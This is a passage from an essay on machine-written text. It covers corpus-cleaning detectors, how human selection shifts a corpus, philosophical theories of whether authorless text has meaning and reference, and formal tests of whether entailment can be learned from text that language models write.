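The remaining option is to use detectors, whose mistakes matter more for cleaning a corpus than for estimating an average. If a developer ran Visokay and colleagues' detector over English-only pages and deleted everything it flagged, the error rates they measured imply that the machine-written share would fall from 33% to about 12.5%. The developer would also delete one in 22 human-written pages. The real result would probably be worse, since lightly edited text is harder to detect and some detectors entirely miss text from some newer models.

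Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, judge whole collections of text instead of single pages, so that mistakes about individual documents can average out. Their program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how sharply the frequencies of rare word sequences drop off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It combines the three measurements into a vector $f$ and compares it with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ for text from before the spread of language models:

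$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

A high score $s$ means the collection differs from older human text in ways typical of machine writing. The covariance term keeps the program from counting the same difference twice when two measurements are correlated. A developer can score a corpus in chunks and delete the chunks with the highest scores.

The program ranked collections correctly by how much machine-written text they contained, even when the text came from families of models it hadn't been calibrated on. But with the first method of setting the threshold, it flagged clean text four times as often as intended. A more careful method brought the false alarm rate close to the target. Legal, medical and programming text needed special attention because people write it in repetitive ways that can resemble machine output.

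It is still unclear whether such cleaning helps a model. Myakala and colleagues trained models on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy that deletion could have reversed. Deleting more than the contaminated share risked removing useful text. Their tests were small and used only English text from a single round of generation. The program also needs a sample of older human text for comparison, so it can't replace the archives.

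A score like this one may protect rare content better than a perfect test of authorship would, because human reprints of a press release add no variety, while varied machine-written text might help. But variety is easy to fake with invented facts, and the score doesn't measure accuracy.

### What a person adds by choosing

People often choose among machine-written texts, for example by asking for several drafts and posting one. Suppose the kettle's owner asks for four reviews without saying what is wrong with it, and posts the one that mentions a leaking lid because her kettle's lid leaks. She didn't write the review, but she checked its claim against a real kettle, which makes it evidence about kettles in a way that the other three drafts are not.

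However, her choice adds little information. Picking one of four drafts conveys at most two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. She also can't pick a draft that mentions the leak unless the model writes one. If the model mentions leaking lids in one of every 1,000 reviews, the chance that at least one of the four drafts does is about 0.4%. If she writes the review herself, she can include the leak however unlikely the model is to mention it. Selection can make rare content more common while models still produce it, but it can't restore content they no longer produce.

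Selection also changes a corpus to suit the tastes of whoever does it. Ferbach and colleagues studied models that train repeatedly on outputs people have picked, and proved that the models shift towards what those people prefer. Myakala and colleagues cite this result as a remedy, provided the curation is reliable. Developers may want the shift, since it resembles the aim of post-training. But even a mild preference can remove a style if the selection is repeated.

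Suppose that 20% of kettle reviews are terse and the rest are chatty. A site generates reviews in pairs and keeps whichever one a reader likes better. When a pair has one of each, readers prefer the chatty review 60% of the time. If $x$ is the share of terse reviews, the share after one round is

$$x' = x^2 + 2x(1-x)\cdot 0.4$$

The next model learns the new share, and the process repeats. Terse reviews fall from 20% to 7.8% after five rounds and 2.7% after ten, although readers chose them in 40% of the mixed pairs. Each choice was reasonable, and no reader wanted terse reviews to disappear. If human reviews with the original 20% terse share made up half of the training text in every round, the terse share would settle at about 17%.

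A site could counteract this by rewarding novelty, one of the standards that Riis lists. Readers would then favour the more unusual of the two reviews, and rare styles would become more common. But a review that invents an unheard-of defect is also unusual, and someone has to know about the kettle to reject it.

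## Whether text without a human author means anything

Suppose one of the unread kettle reviews from the shop's script reads, "The lid leaks after a month." A shopper can understand it and may decide not to buy the kettle. Philosophers and literary critics disagree about whether the review means what she takes it to mean or she has read a meaning into it.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "means", because theories that seem to contradict each other are sometimes about different senses of it. A person can mean something by a sentence, a sentence can mean something in English, and a name can refer to a particular thing, as "Shakespeare" refers to one poet. Lederman and Mahowald point out that words might refer to something even if the system that produced them is not a speaker and refers to nothing itself.

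### Meaning as a speaker's intention

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice analysed what it is for a speaker to mean something. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* sets out Grice's analysis in three parts. The speaker intends an audience to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because they recognise it. The kettle's owner had all three intentions when she wrote her own review. She wanted readers to believe that the lid leaks, to see that she was telling them so, and to believe it partly because a buyer was telling them.

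Grice's conditions separate telling people something from merely causing them to believe it. If the owner secretly leaves the kettle in a puddle for her husband to find, he will conclude that it leaks, but she hasn't told him. In Leighton's example, someone shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic. People may run for the exits, but the person meant nothing by the shout.

By this standard, nobody meant the shop's review. The shopkeeper wanted reviews but did not intend to tell anyone about this lid. The model could have meant it only if it had intentions about what readers would recognise, and Leighton takes it as widely agreed that models have none.

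Leighton objects that Grice's conditions exclude a lot of ordinary language. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie is communicating, though she doesn't intend her parents to recognize her intentions. People who say "How's it going?" usually aren't trying to make anyone believe anything. When a priest says "I now pronounce you", his office gives the words their force, whatever he is privately thinking. These are good reasons not to treat Grice's analysis as a definition of all language use, but weaker reasons to reject it as an account of testimony, in which one person tells another how things are, as a product review is supposed to do.

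The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took a more extreme position in "Against Theory" (1982). They imagined someone walking on a beach who finds the first stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand. A wave then leaves the second stanza. The walker can suppose that some agent wrote the poem, perhaps the sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or that natural processes made the marks by accident. If the marks are accidental, Knapp and Michaels argue, they only resemble words. In their view, a text's meaning is the same as its author's intention, so a text that nobody intended has no meaning. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* quotes their conclusion that "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions."

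The critic Stanley Fish later gave a similar example, a rock on which erosion has carved something like the word "help". He wrote that once you decide nature did it, you lose all interest in interpreting it. That may be true of rocks, but many people still interpret an answer on their screen when they know a program wrote it.

Another critic, Toril Moi, objects that we immediately recognise the words in the sand as words, and wonders how she could make herself see them as mere marks. *Against Theory, now with bots!* replies that anyone who reads them as words is already treating them as intended. Readers could well do this, but even if they always assume an author, it doesn't follow that a text without one is meaningless.

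In *What if?*, Bewes objects instead that Michaels now uses "intention" too broadly. Bewes cites Toni Morrison's argument that the history of African Americans can be read in the work of Edgar Allan Poe, Willa Cather and Ernest Hemingway, whatever those authors intended. If Michaels counts such meanings as part of an author's intention, his claim that meaning is intention rules out very little, but if he doesn't, texts can mean things their authors did not intend.

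The beach example also leaves out copying. Even an accidental photocopy of a page of Wordsworth gets its words from someone who meant them, so an account of machine-written text needs to cover copies as well as text produced by agents or waves.

### Meaning in the language and its readers

Roland Barthes argued in "The Death of the Author" (1967) that an author has no special authority over what a text means. He described a text as a space in which "a variety of writings, none of them original, blend and clash". Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, suggests that this could also describe a language model. He thinks the success of language models supports theories in which meaning is a collective product of language rather than something individual minds put into it.

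Leif Weatherby makes a related case in his book *Language Machines*, which Farrell (2025) reviews in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*. Weatherby draws on structuralism, which explains the meaning of a sign by its relations to other signs. "Lid", for instance, would get its meaning from its relations to words such as "pot", "handle" and "open". A language model learns only relations of this kind, yet it writes recognisable language. Weatherby concludes that theorists should stop treating reference to the world as the foundation of meaning. He still gives people a special role, holding that a model can write poetry but only a person can write a poem, because a poem unites poetry with an intention.

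The success of language models is weaker evidence for this view than it may seem. Models learn relations between words, and those relations exist because people used the words to talk about lids and pots. The models' success shows that a program with no evident intentions can write fluently after training on such text, but not that its writing would mean anything if nobody had ever used the language to talk about the world.

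Underwood also notes a complication for Barthes. Developers got better results when they trained a model to distinguish its own words from the user's and to treat the user's words as an instruction. If authors didn't matter at all, training it to predict the next word of a corpus should have been enough. Underwood concludes that ChatGPT had to reconstruct a provisional "author-function", a term he takes from Michel Foucault.

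Some writers locate meaning in the reader instead. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argue in *Robotica* (2018) that US free-speech protection should cover the output of programs because the people who receive it find it meaningful. *Against Theory, now with bots!* objects that this argument would also protect a voice assistant's answers if it gave the same conspiracy theory in response to every question and the average person found that useful.

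Readers can also be wrong about what a text means, which would be impossible if it meant whatever they found in it. *Texts Without Authors*, a philosophy paper about literature written with AI, gives the example of a reader who takes *Animal Farm* as an allegory of the 2016 US election. That reading is wrong because George Orwell published the book in 1945.

Conventionalists avoid this problem by appealing to public rules. In English, "The lid leaks after a month" means that a lid leaks after a month, whoever or whatever produced the sentence. Conventionalism also explains why an author can't make "the apple is red" mean that the banana is yellow just by intending it. It gives the simplest explanation of how the shopper understands the review.

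However, the rules of English apply to the sentence in general, so they do not determine which lid a particular review is about. They also give a sentence about Shakespeare the same meaning whether a biographer wrote it or the wind blew sand into its shape. A conventionalist can accept that, but must then find another way to explain why only the biographer has said something about Shakespeare.

*Texts Without Authors* compares six theories of literary meaning and finds that only conventionalism and postulated author hypothetical intentionalism can work without an actual author. It favours the second, on which a text means whatever an informed audience would best suppose that an ideal author, with full mastery of the language, had meant by it. Its objection to conventionalism is that conventions can't explain what a work means as a whole. For example, Caroline Bergvall's *Via* consists of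 the opening of Dante's *Inferno* in Italian followed by 47 English translations. The work is about translation, although this isn't stated in any individual passage.

But a person shaped *Via*, since Bergvall selected and arranged the translations. The same is true of the paper's other main example, a novella that Stephen Marche wrote mostly with AI. The paper's own classification also depends on people. Rocks that happen to spell out a verse are an "Illusory Text", which isn't really a text. If an artist photographs the rocks and presents the words for others to read, they become an "Artificial Text", which has no author but can have a meaning.

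This classification makes the shop's review a doubtful case, because nobody looked at it before the script posted it. The paper doesn't discuss training data, but under its definitions a synthetic document that goes straight into a training corpus seems to be an Illusory Text, because nobody presents it to readers. This wouldn't follow if running a script counts as presenting a text.

The theory probably describes how the shopper reads. She imagines a disappointed buyer and works out what that buyer would be telling her. This helps her understand the review, but she has no reason to believe it because no such buyer exists.

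### How names reach things

Some researchers, notably Bender and Koller, doubt that training on text alone can teach a system what words mean, since a text-only model has never seen a kettle or anything else that words refer to. Philosophers called externalists reply that people regularly refer to things they have never encountered and know almost nothing about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) give the example of Luke, who reads that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete and texts this to a friend. That sentence is all Luke has read about Peano. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's message is still about Peano, which is why it is false. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they wouldn't have said anything about either man.

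Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of the name. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano himself, and the ants don't. The philosopher Saul Kripke described such histories as chains, in which someone names a thing and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, quote Kripke's condition on each link, that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he isn't talking about the emperor when he calls the animal.

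Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general words. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they say "elm" they are talking about elms, partly because they defer to experts who know the difference.

If this is right, a model's lack of experience does not by itself prevent its words from referring to things. The words in its corpus have histories that connect them to things, even though the model has no access to those histories. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a man called Izzy who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a text screen as his only contact with the world. He learns to exchange messages, and most people would accept that he is talking about Peano when he writes "Peano".

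Izzy's case is a good reply to the view that reference requires seeing and touching things. It helps less with the question of intentions, because he presumably has them, as his message "Get me out of here!" suggests. Mandelkern and Linzen recognise that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which small children have and ants don't. They leave open whether models have it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn against making this condition trivial. Putnam required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers, so an inherited causal link to human usage might not be enough.

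Cappelen and Dever accept that AI systems lack such intentions and propose to change the theory. They think Kripke described how humans refer, and that a more abstract description could also cover machines. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates loan applicants. They suggest that its label "high risk" refers to high risk because training rewarded the program for matching cases that people had labelled that way. But if the programmers wrongly labelled three reliable borrowers as high risk, it is hard to say whether the label refers to high risk or to being either high risk or one of those three people. Cappelen and Dever would settle such cases by choosing the theory that gives people who interpret the program the most knowledge.

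Lederman and Mahowald think this principle is too generous. Suppose a frog has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounds like "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the frog isn't using an English word.

### Meaning at second hand

Lederman and Mahowald account for machine-written text by distinguishing basic from derivative meaning, which requires neither a new theory of reference nor any intentions in the model. They call a word's meaning basic when an agent, a being with beliefs, desires and intentions, produces the word directly. A word has derivative meaning when the right kind of causal chain connects it to a word with basic meaning. For example, "Shakespeare" has derivative meaning in an accidental photocopy and in the 423rd copy of a printed biography.

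Language models mostly write new sentences, so the photocopier comparison can't fully explain how their text could have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald start with a much simpler program, which copies single words at random from its corpus. Each word is a copy of one that somebody used, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. Most of the strings are gibberish, but very occasionally the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck. They argue that the words in that sentence have derivative meaning but the sentence itself has none, because nothing from the original text binds its words together.

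Another program takes a whole sentence and replaces each name in it with a random name from the corpus. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which perhaps nobody has ever written. That sentence is false, but it says something about Plato. The program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure along with its other words.

A language model has no single original sentence to preserve, so it must pass on some more general feature of its corpus. Grammar isn't enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical and means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. They give a rough test of whether a model is sensitive to this feature:

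1. If its training text were intelligible, would the model reliably produce intelligible text?
2. If its training text were unintelligible, would the model reliably produce unintelligible text?

Modern models pass both parts, because they nearly always write text that people can understand and would write gibberish if they had trained on gibberish. A model that looks back only one word doesn't do well enough. It can produce "Shakespeare wrote plays", but it adds "plays" only because that word often follows "wrote", not because of any direct connection to "Shakespeare". Lederman and Mahowald judge that longer sentences from such a model, or from one that looks back two words (a trigram model), probably have no meaning as wholes.

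On this account, the shop's review means that the lid leaks after a month. Its words come from people who wrote about lids and leaks, and they are arranged as they are because what those people wrote was intelligible. The product name came from the shop's list, so the review is also about a particular kettle. The review therefore makes a meaningful claim, although nobody has checked it.

A sceptic could compare such sentences to counterfeit coins. A good counterfeiting machine reliably produces things that look like money, because real money looks that way, but they are still fakes. The analogy may not hold, because a coin needs an official issuer and a sentence doesn't obviously need one. Even so, it targets the step that most needs defending. Intelligibility means only that someone *could* understand a string, and Lederman and Mahowald have to explain why reliably producing such strings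 gives the strings an actual meaning. They rely largely on judgements about examples, and someone who shares Knapp and Michaels's view would judge the examples differently.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald raise a more specific problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task correctly, nobody had used that name for him before, so the model had no earlier use to copy. The problem is even clearer if a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, because the things it names didn't exist before.

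They consider four ways in which human intentions might explain such names, and find problems with each:

- The people who gave feedback during post-training might supply the intentions. But models without such training can probably do the task too.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures nobody has thought about. But a team could build an identical model only to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if its words meant nothing for that reason.
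- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance.
- Readers might supply the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it has trouble excluding the frog.

If the model itself has intentions, its text can have meaning without a human author. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. The explanation must make accurate predictions in many situations, and the predictions must be easy to work out. An apple doesn't want to fall, because gravity explains its fall better. But suppose you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe her. It will probably say that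 she teaches students and reads French. You can easily predict this by assuming that the model believes what you told it, but you could hardly predict it by calculating with the model's weights.

If interpretationists are right, a model could introduce a name as a person does. It could also be the author of the shop's review, even though no human wrote it. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence, and that on many views even spiders and fish have beliefs and desires. Critics see this low standard as a reason to doubt that interpretationism captures what Grice meant by an intention. Models also contradict themselves, and if they did so about everything, attributing beliefs to them would no longer explain much.

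Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the simpler view that most machine-written text has derivative meaning but invented names like "Marion Starlight" don't refer to anyone. This is a small concession as long as most names in machine-written text are ones people already use.

### When models learn from models

Lederman and Mahowald assume that models train largely on human text. That assumption is becoming less safe. Models probably wrote much of the text used to train Trinity Large, and *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic training recipe. I extend Lederman and Mahowald's account to a case they don't consider, in which a second model learns only from the first model's output, and a third only from the second's.

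Individual words present little difficulty for the account. The 423rd copy of a biography already comes at the end of a chain from the manuscript through the typesetting to the printed book, and the account sets no limit on the number of steps. If the third model writes "lid", the word can be traced back through two corpora of machine-written text to people who were talking about lids.

The binding between words has to survive every link, so each model must pass both parts of the sensitivity test and its training text must be meaningful. A model that turns gibberish into gibberish passes the test but has no meaningful sentences to pass on. If 1% of sentences become unintelligible at each link and none recover, about 90% are still intelligible after ten links and about 37% after a hundred. The test requires a model to produce intelligible text "reliably" but gives no number, so there is no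 exact point at which the chain breaks. If only one sentence in 10,000 made sense, it would be a fluke, like an intelligible sentence from the program that picks single words.

Experiments on model collapse include chains that pass that test and chains that fail it. The ninth generation in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment described jackrabbits with blue and yellow tails, which is absurd, but a reader can understand it. Liu and Han's chain with Granite-3.3-2B fails the test even though it started from human text, because nearly all the texts in its third generation were partly strings of symbols.

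A filter could pick out the few sensible strings from such a model's output. The whole process would then be sensitive to intelligibility again, but only because the filter applies a standard for what is sensible. That standard could come from a person or from a program that learned from human text. Either way, the chain would have a new connection to people who understand the language.

Names need a separate test, because a text can remain intelligible while its names come to refer to different things. Kripke's condition was that each speaker intends to keep a name's reference. A photocopier needs no intentions because it only repeats what someone wrote, but a language model puts names into new sentences. If Kripke's condition applies to language models and they have no intentions, the chain of reference breaks at the first model, regardless of how many follow. If interpretationists are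 right, every model in the chain might meet the condition. If derivative reference requires only copying, as Lederman and Mahowald suggest, names can keep their reference through any number of models, even though nothing in the process aims to preserve it.

A speaker who intends to use a name as others do can still change what it refers to. In "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), Gareth Evans discussed the name "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He meant to follow the existing use, but the name now refers to the island. Evans suggested that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it.

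Something similar could happen in a chain of language models. Suppose a company sells a steel kettle called the Tarn and a glass one called the Tarn Plus, and the first model occasionally mixes them up. Later models train on the mistakes and add more. By the fifth model, nearly everything in the reviews of "the Tarn" describes the glass kettle. If only a name's history determines what it refers to, these are false reviews of the steel kettle. By Evans's standard, the name may have started to refer to the glass one.

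I think the reference would usually stay where it was. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano was true of someone else, but he was still talking about Peano. SmolLM2 got several facts about the architect Paul Revere Williams wrong, but it was still Williams it was wrong about. The reference of "Madagascar" changed because people went on to use the name for the island on maps and in their dealings with the place. Models that only exchange text about the Tarn have no kettle in front of them to attach the name to. The shift becomes much more likely when people join in, for example when shoppers who have read the reviews start calling the glass kettle "the Tarn".

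Invented names are a harder case. If "Marion Starlight" appears in the first model's output, the second model can learn the name and use it like any other. Whether its uses refer to Robespierre depends on whether the first model's did. If so, the chain of reference begins with a machine; if not, the second model has no reference to inherit, however often the name appears. Each generation of models can add more such names, which makes it harder to accept the simple answer that they don't refer to anything. Names of fictional characters don't add to this problem, since they don't refer to real people in human writing either.

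Leighton raises a different worry about long chains, which is that the connection to the world may "wash out" as content passes from people who perceive things to speakers, then to texts, and then to statistical training. Information theory makes part of this worry precise. Let $W$ be the facts about kettles, $C_0$ the human reviews, and $C_n$ the reviews written by the $n$th model, which learns only from $C_{n-1}$. If $I$ measures how much the reviews reveal about the facts, then

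$$I(W; C_0) \ge I(W; C_1) \ge I(W; C_2) \ge \dots$$

This result, the data processing inequality, means that each model in the chain can keep or lose the information about kettles in its training text but cannot add to it. For example, suppose that 30% of human reviews of one kettle mention a leak, compared with 10% for another, and that each model reproduces only 80% of the difference in its training text. The gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 6.6 after five models and 2.1 after ten. The tenth model's reviews might all be intelligible, and therefore meaningful by Lederman and Mahowald's test, but a shopper would need thousands of them to tell which kettle is more likely to leak.

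## What authors' intentions teach a model about meaning

A model that trains on the shop's unread review gets only a string of words, even if the review means that the lid leaks. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model can't learn what such strings mean from the strings alone, even when people wrote every word of the corpus. One reply is that people's aims affect which sentences they put next to each other, so a large corpus does contain evidence about meaning. If so, it could matter a great deal whether the writers had any aims.

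### Learning from form alone

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between a form and what people use it to communicate. They write this relation as a set of pairs, $M \subseteq E \times I$, each joining an expression in $E$ to a communicative intention in $I$. A training corpus contains only the expressions, and in their view a model can't learn the intentions from expressions alone, however many there are.

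Bender and Koller (2020) use a story about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it gradually learns to predict the replies very well. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply used to follow similar messages. It has never seen a coconut or a rope. Finally, a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

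Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible answers to such questions, which counts against the prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a demanding enough test. This doesn't settle the argument, because current models also learn from human feedback and many train on images. Bender and Koller could also reply that the islander herself gives the answer its meaning, as she did with the octopus's remark about the catapult.

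### What truthful writers leave behind

In their 2022 paper, Merrill and colleagues described a corpus as an average over writers' beliefs and formalized the reply to Bender and Koller. They focused on entailment, one part of meaning. A sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ if $y$ is true in every possible situation, or world, in which $x$ is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round.

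They began with a very crude writer, the uniformly truthful speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences that are true in the world as the writer believes it to be. If $n(w)$ sentences are true in world $w$, each has a probability of $1/n(w)$, and false sentences have a probability of zero. Ending the text counts as one more sentence, $e$, which is true in every world. For a corpus by such writers, Merrill and colleagues proved that

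$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx)$$

where $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ and continues with $y$. Anyone who has just written $x$ believes $x$. If $x$ entails $y$, that writer also believes $y$, and is as likely to write $y$ next as to repeat $x$. If $x$ doesn't entail $y$, some writers believe $x$ without believing $y$. They never continue with $y$, so $p(xy)$ is lower than $p(xx)$.

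Suppose, adapting an example from the paper, that John has zero, one, two or three cats, and that each is equally likely. Let $x$ be "John has at least two cats", $y$ "John has at least one cat" and $z$ "John has no cats". A writer who thinks John has two or three cats can truthfully choose $x$, $y$ or $e$, each with a probability of 1/3. A writer who thinks he has one can choose $y$ or $e$, and a writer who thinks he has none can choose $z$ or $e$, each with a probability of 1/2. Therefore

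$$p(xx) = p(xy) = p(yx) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) = \tfrac{1}{18}$$

$$p(yy) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) = \tfrac{17}{144}$$

Since $p(xy)$ equals $p(xx)$, $x$ entails $y$. But $y$ does not entail $x$, because that would require $p(yx)$ to equal $p(yy)$, and it is less than half as large. Someone who had never heard of cats could work out from these four numbers which sentence entails the other.

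This answers only part of Bender and Koller's argument. If "kettles" replaced "cats" throughout the example, every probability would stay the same, so a reader who knew all the entailments still couldn't pick out a cat. Merrill and colleagues accept that they use "meaning" in an inferentialist sense, in which meaning consists of what follows from what. For Bender and Koller, meaning has to connect language to something outside it. The theorem can't settle which sense is right, but it shows that entailments between sentences can produce patterns in form alone.

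### Writers who avoid stating the obvious

Real writers choose among true sentences, trying to tell readers something new without going on too long, as Grice expected of cooperative speakers. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), an evaluation of small language models, gives examples of speakers who fail to do this. When Leslie asks Joan what she saw at the zoo, the answer "Some animals" is true but, unlike "The lions", tells Leslie almost nothing. When Joan asks Thomas for his favourite fruit, the answer "Watermelon which is a fruit" includes something she already knows.

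Merrill and colleagues put both demands into a formal model, the Gricean speaker, who writes a text $z$ in world $w$ with a probability of

$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(z; w) - c(z)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the information in the text, measured by how much it raises the probability that a listener gives to the world $w$. The cost $c$ might be the text's length, and $\alpha$ sets how much information counts against cost. After "John has at least two cats", the sentence "John has at least one cat" has a cost but no information, so a Gricean speaker will rarely write it. For a corpus by such speakers, the theorem becomes

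$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(xe)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(ye)}$$

Each side compares writing $y$ with stopping. On the right, the new $y$ immediately repeats $y$ and can't add anything, so the ratio depends only on the effort of writing $y$. If the ratio on the left is the same, $y$ seems to add nothing after $x$ either.

The "if and only if" is too strong, because the test can also come out positive when $y$ nearly contradicts $x$, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledged in an erratum. For example, "The town is not in North America" and "The town is in a US state" can both be true only if the town is in Hawaii. In the few worlds where both are true, the second sentence is very informative, which can make up for all the worlds where it is false when the test averages over them. Equality of the two ratios is therefore necessary for entailment but not sufficient.

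The test also requires accurate probabilities, which are hard to estimate because most sentences are rare. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting would require about $10^{10}$ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. In their formula, each additional word multiplies the requirement by 21. If a sentence averages 20 tokens, the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large would be enough for five-word sentences but not six-word ones.

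A language model can do better than counting because it generalises from similar sentences. But the test also needs $p(yy)$, the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. People do this so rarely that a model can badly misjudge the probability with almost no effect on its loss.

Merrill and colleagues tried the test on an artificial language with seven utterances and three worlds. They trained a trigram model on up to ten million texts produced by a simulated Gricean speaker. The model's probabilities distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance, and better than simple counts of whole texts did. The speaker was a formula in a program and, like the authors in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, had no beliefs and nothing to tell anyone. The trigram model could still learn something about entailment because the formula chose utterances as an informative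 speaker would.

### A corpus from a writer with no beliefs

The cats example can show what happens when a language model writes the next corpus. Merrill and colleagues don't consider this case, so the calculation below extends their theory and is not one of their results.

Suppose a model has learned the probabilities in the truthful writers' corpus exactly. It generates each sentence based only on the sentences before it. After $x$, for example, it generates $x$, $y$ or $e$ with a probability of 1/3 each. If we sample a new corpus from the model, every text has the same probability in it as in the old one. Both tests therefore give the same answers as before, although the model has no beliefs about how many cats John has.

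Now suppose the model overuses "John has at least one cat". At every step the weight of $y$ doubles, and the program rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After $x$, the probability of $y$ rises to 1/2, while $x$ and $e$ fall to 1/4 each. The first test fails, because the model is now twice as likely to continue with $y$ as to repeat $x$. The second test still works, because after either $x$ or $y$ the model is twice as likely to write $y$ as to stop. After $y$, the probabilities of writing $y$ and stopping were 17/42 each, and they are now 34/59 and 17/59. Overusing $y$ has the same effect as lowering its cost, and the second test works whatever each sentence costs.

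If the model overuses $y$ only after $x$, the second test fails too, because the ratio is 2 after $x$ but still 1 after $y$.

| The next corpus | First test: $y$ and $x$ after $x$ | Second test: $y$ against stopping, after $x$ and after $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 1/3 and 1/3, passes | 1 and 1, passes |
| $y$ doubled everywhere | 1/2 and 1/4, fails | 2 and 2, passes |
| $y$ doubled only after $x$ | 1/2 and 1/4, fails | 2 and 1, fails |

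A habit can also make a false entailment appear to hold. In the original corpus, a writer who has just written "at least one" is 8/17 as likely to continue with "at least two" as to stop. If a model multiplies the weight of that continuation by 17/8, the ratio becomes 1, and the second test wrongly indicates that having at least one cat entails having at least two.

In all of these cases, the model's lack of beliefs and intentions did not by itself harm what a later model could learn about entailment. Distortion caused the harm, and distortion that depended on the context caused more than distortion that applied everywhere. A lack of intentions is also harmless by itself to any other test that uses only the probabilities of texts, since a perfect copy leaves those probabilities unchanged. Merrill and colleagues also prove that a test of this kind exists for speakers who aren't Gricean, as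 long as a difference in what sentences mean affects what the speakers write. But the proof gives no method for finding the test, and a computer might not be able to run it.

No real model is a perfect copy, so whether the test works depends on which distortions the model introduces. Lowering the temperature would be harmless here if programs applied it to whole sentences. A temperature of 0.5, for example, would square every ratio, and equal ratios stay equal when squared. However, sampling programs apply temperature to one token at a time and rescale after each token by an amount that depends on the text so far, so the probability of $y$ can change by one factor after $x$ and by another after $y$. Cutting off the least likely continuations, as top-p sampling does, may be worse. If this removes a rare sentence both after $x$ and after itself, both ratios are zero, and the test comes out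 positive whether or not the sentence has anything to do with $x$.

Machine-written text can also distort the relation between how confident a sentence sounds and how much its writer knows. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies to language models the Gricean norm that the two should match. It contrasts a modest sentence about sleep and memory, which begins "Some studies suggest", with one that begins "Without question" and calls the consequences "nothing short of profound". No single body of evidence could justify the second. A model can learn what "may" and "without question" indicate from careful writers, who choose between them according to their evidence, but not from a writer that uses strong phrases for effect. SmolLM2 made a small change of this kind when it replaced "some 2,500 buildings" with "more than 2,500".

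### Why the test runs backwards in real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the Gricean test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. These models are now old, but the result also says something about human writers. The researchers used collections of ordinary English sentence pairs in which people had marked whether the first sentence entails the second. From each model's probabilities they calculated

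$$\log\frac{p(xy)}{p(xe)} - \log\frac{p(yy)}{p(ye)}$$

which should be about zero if $x$ entails $y$ and higher if it doesn't, contradictions aside.

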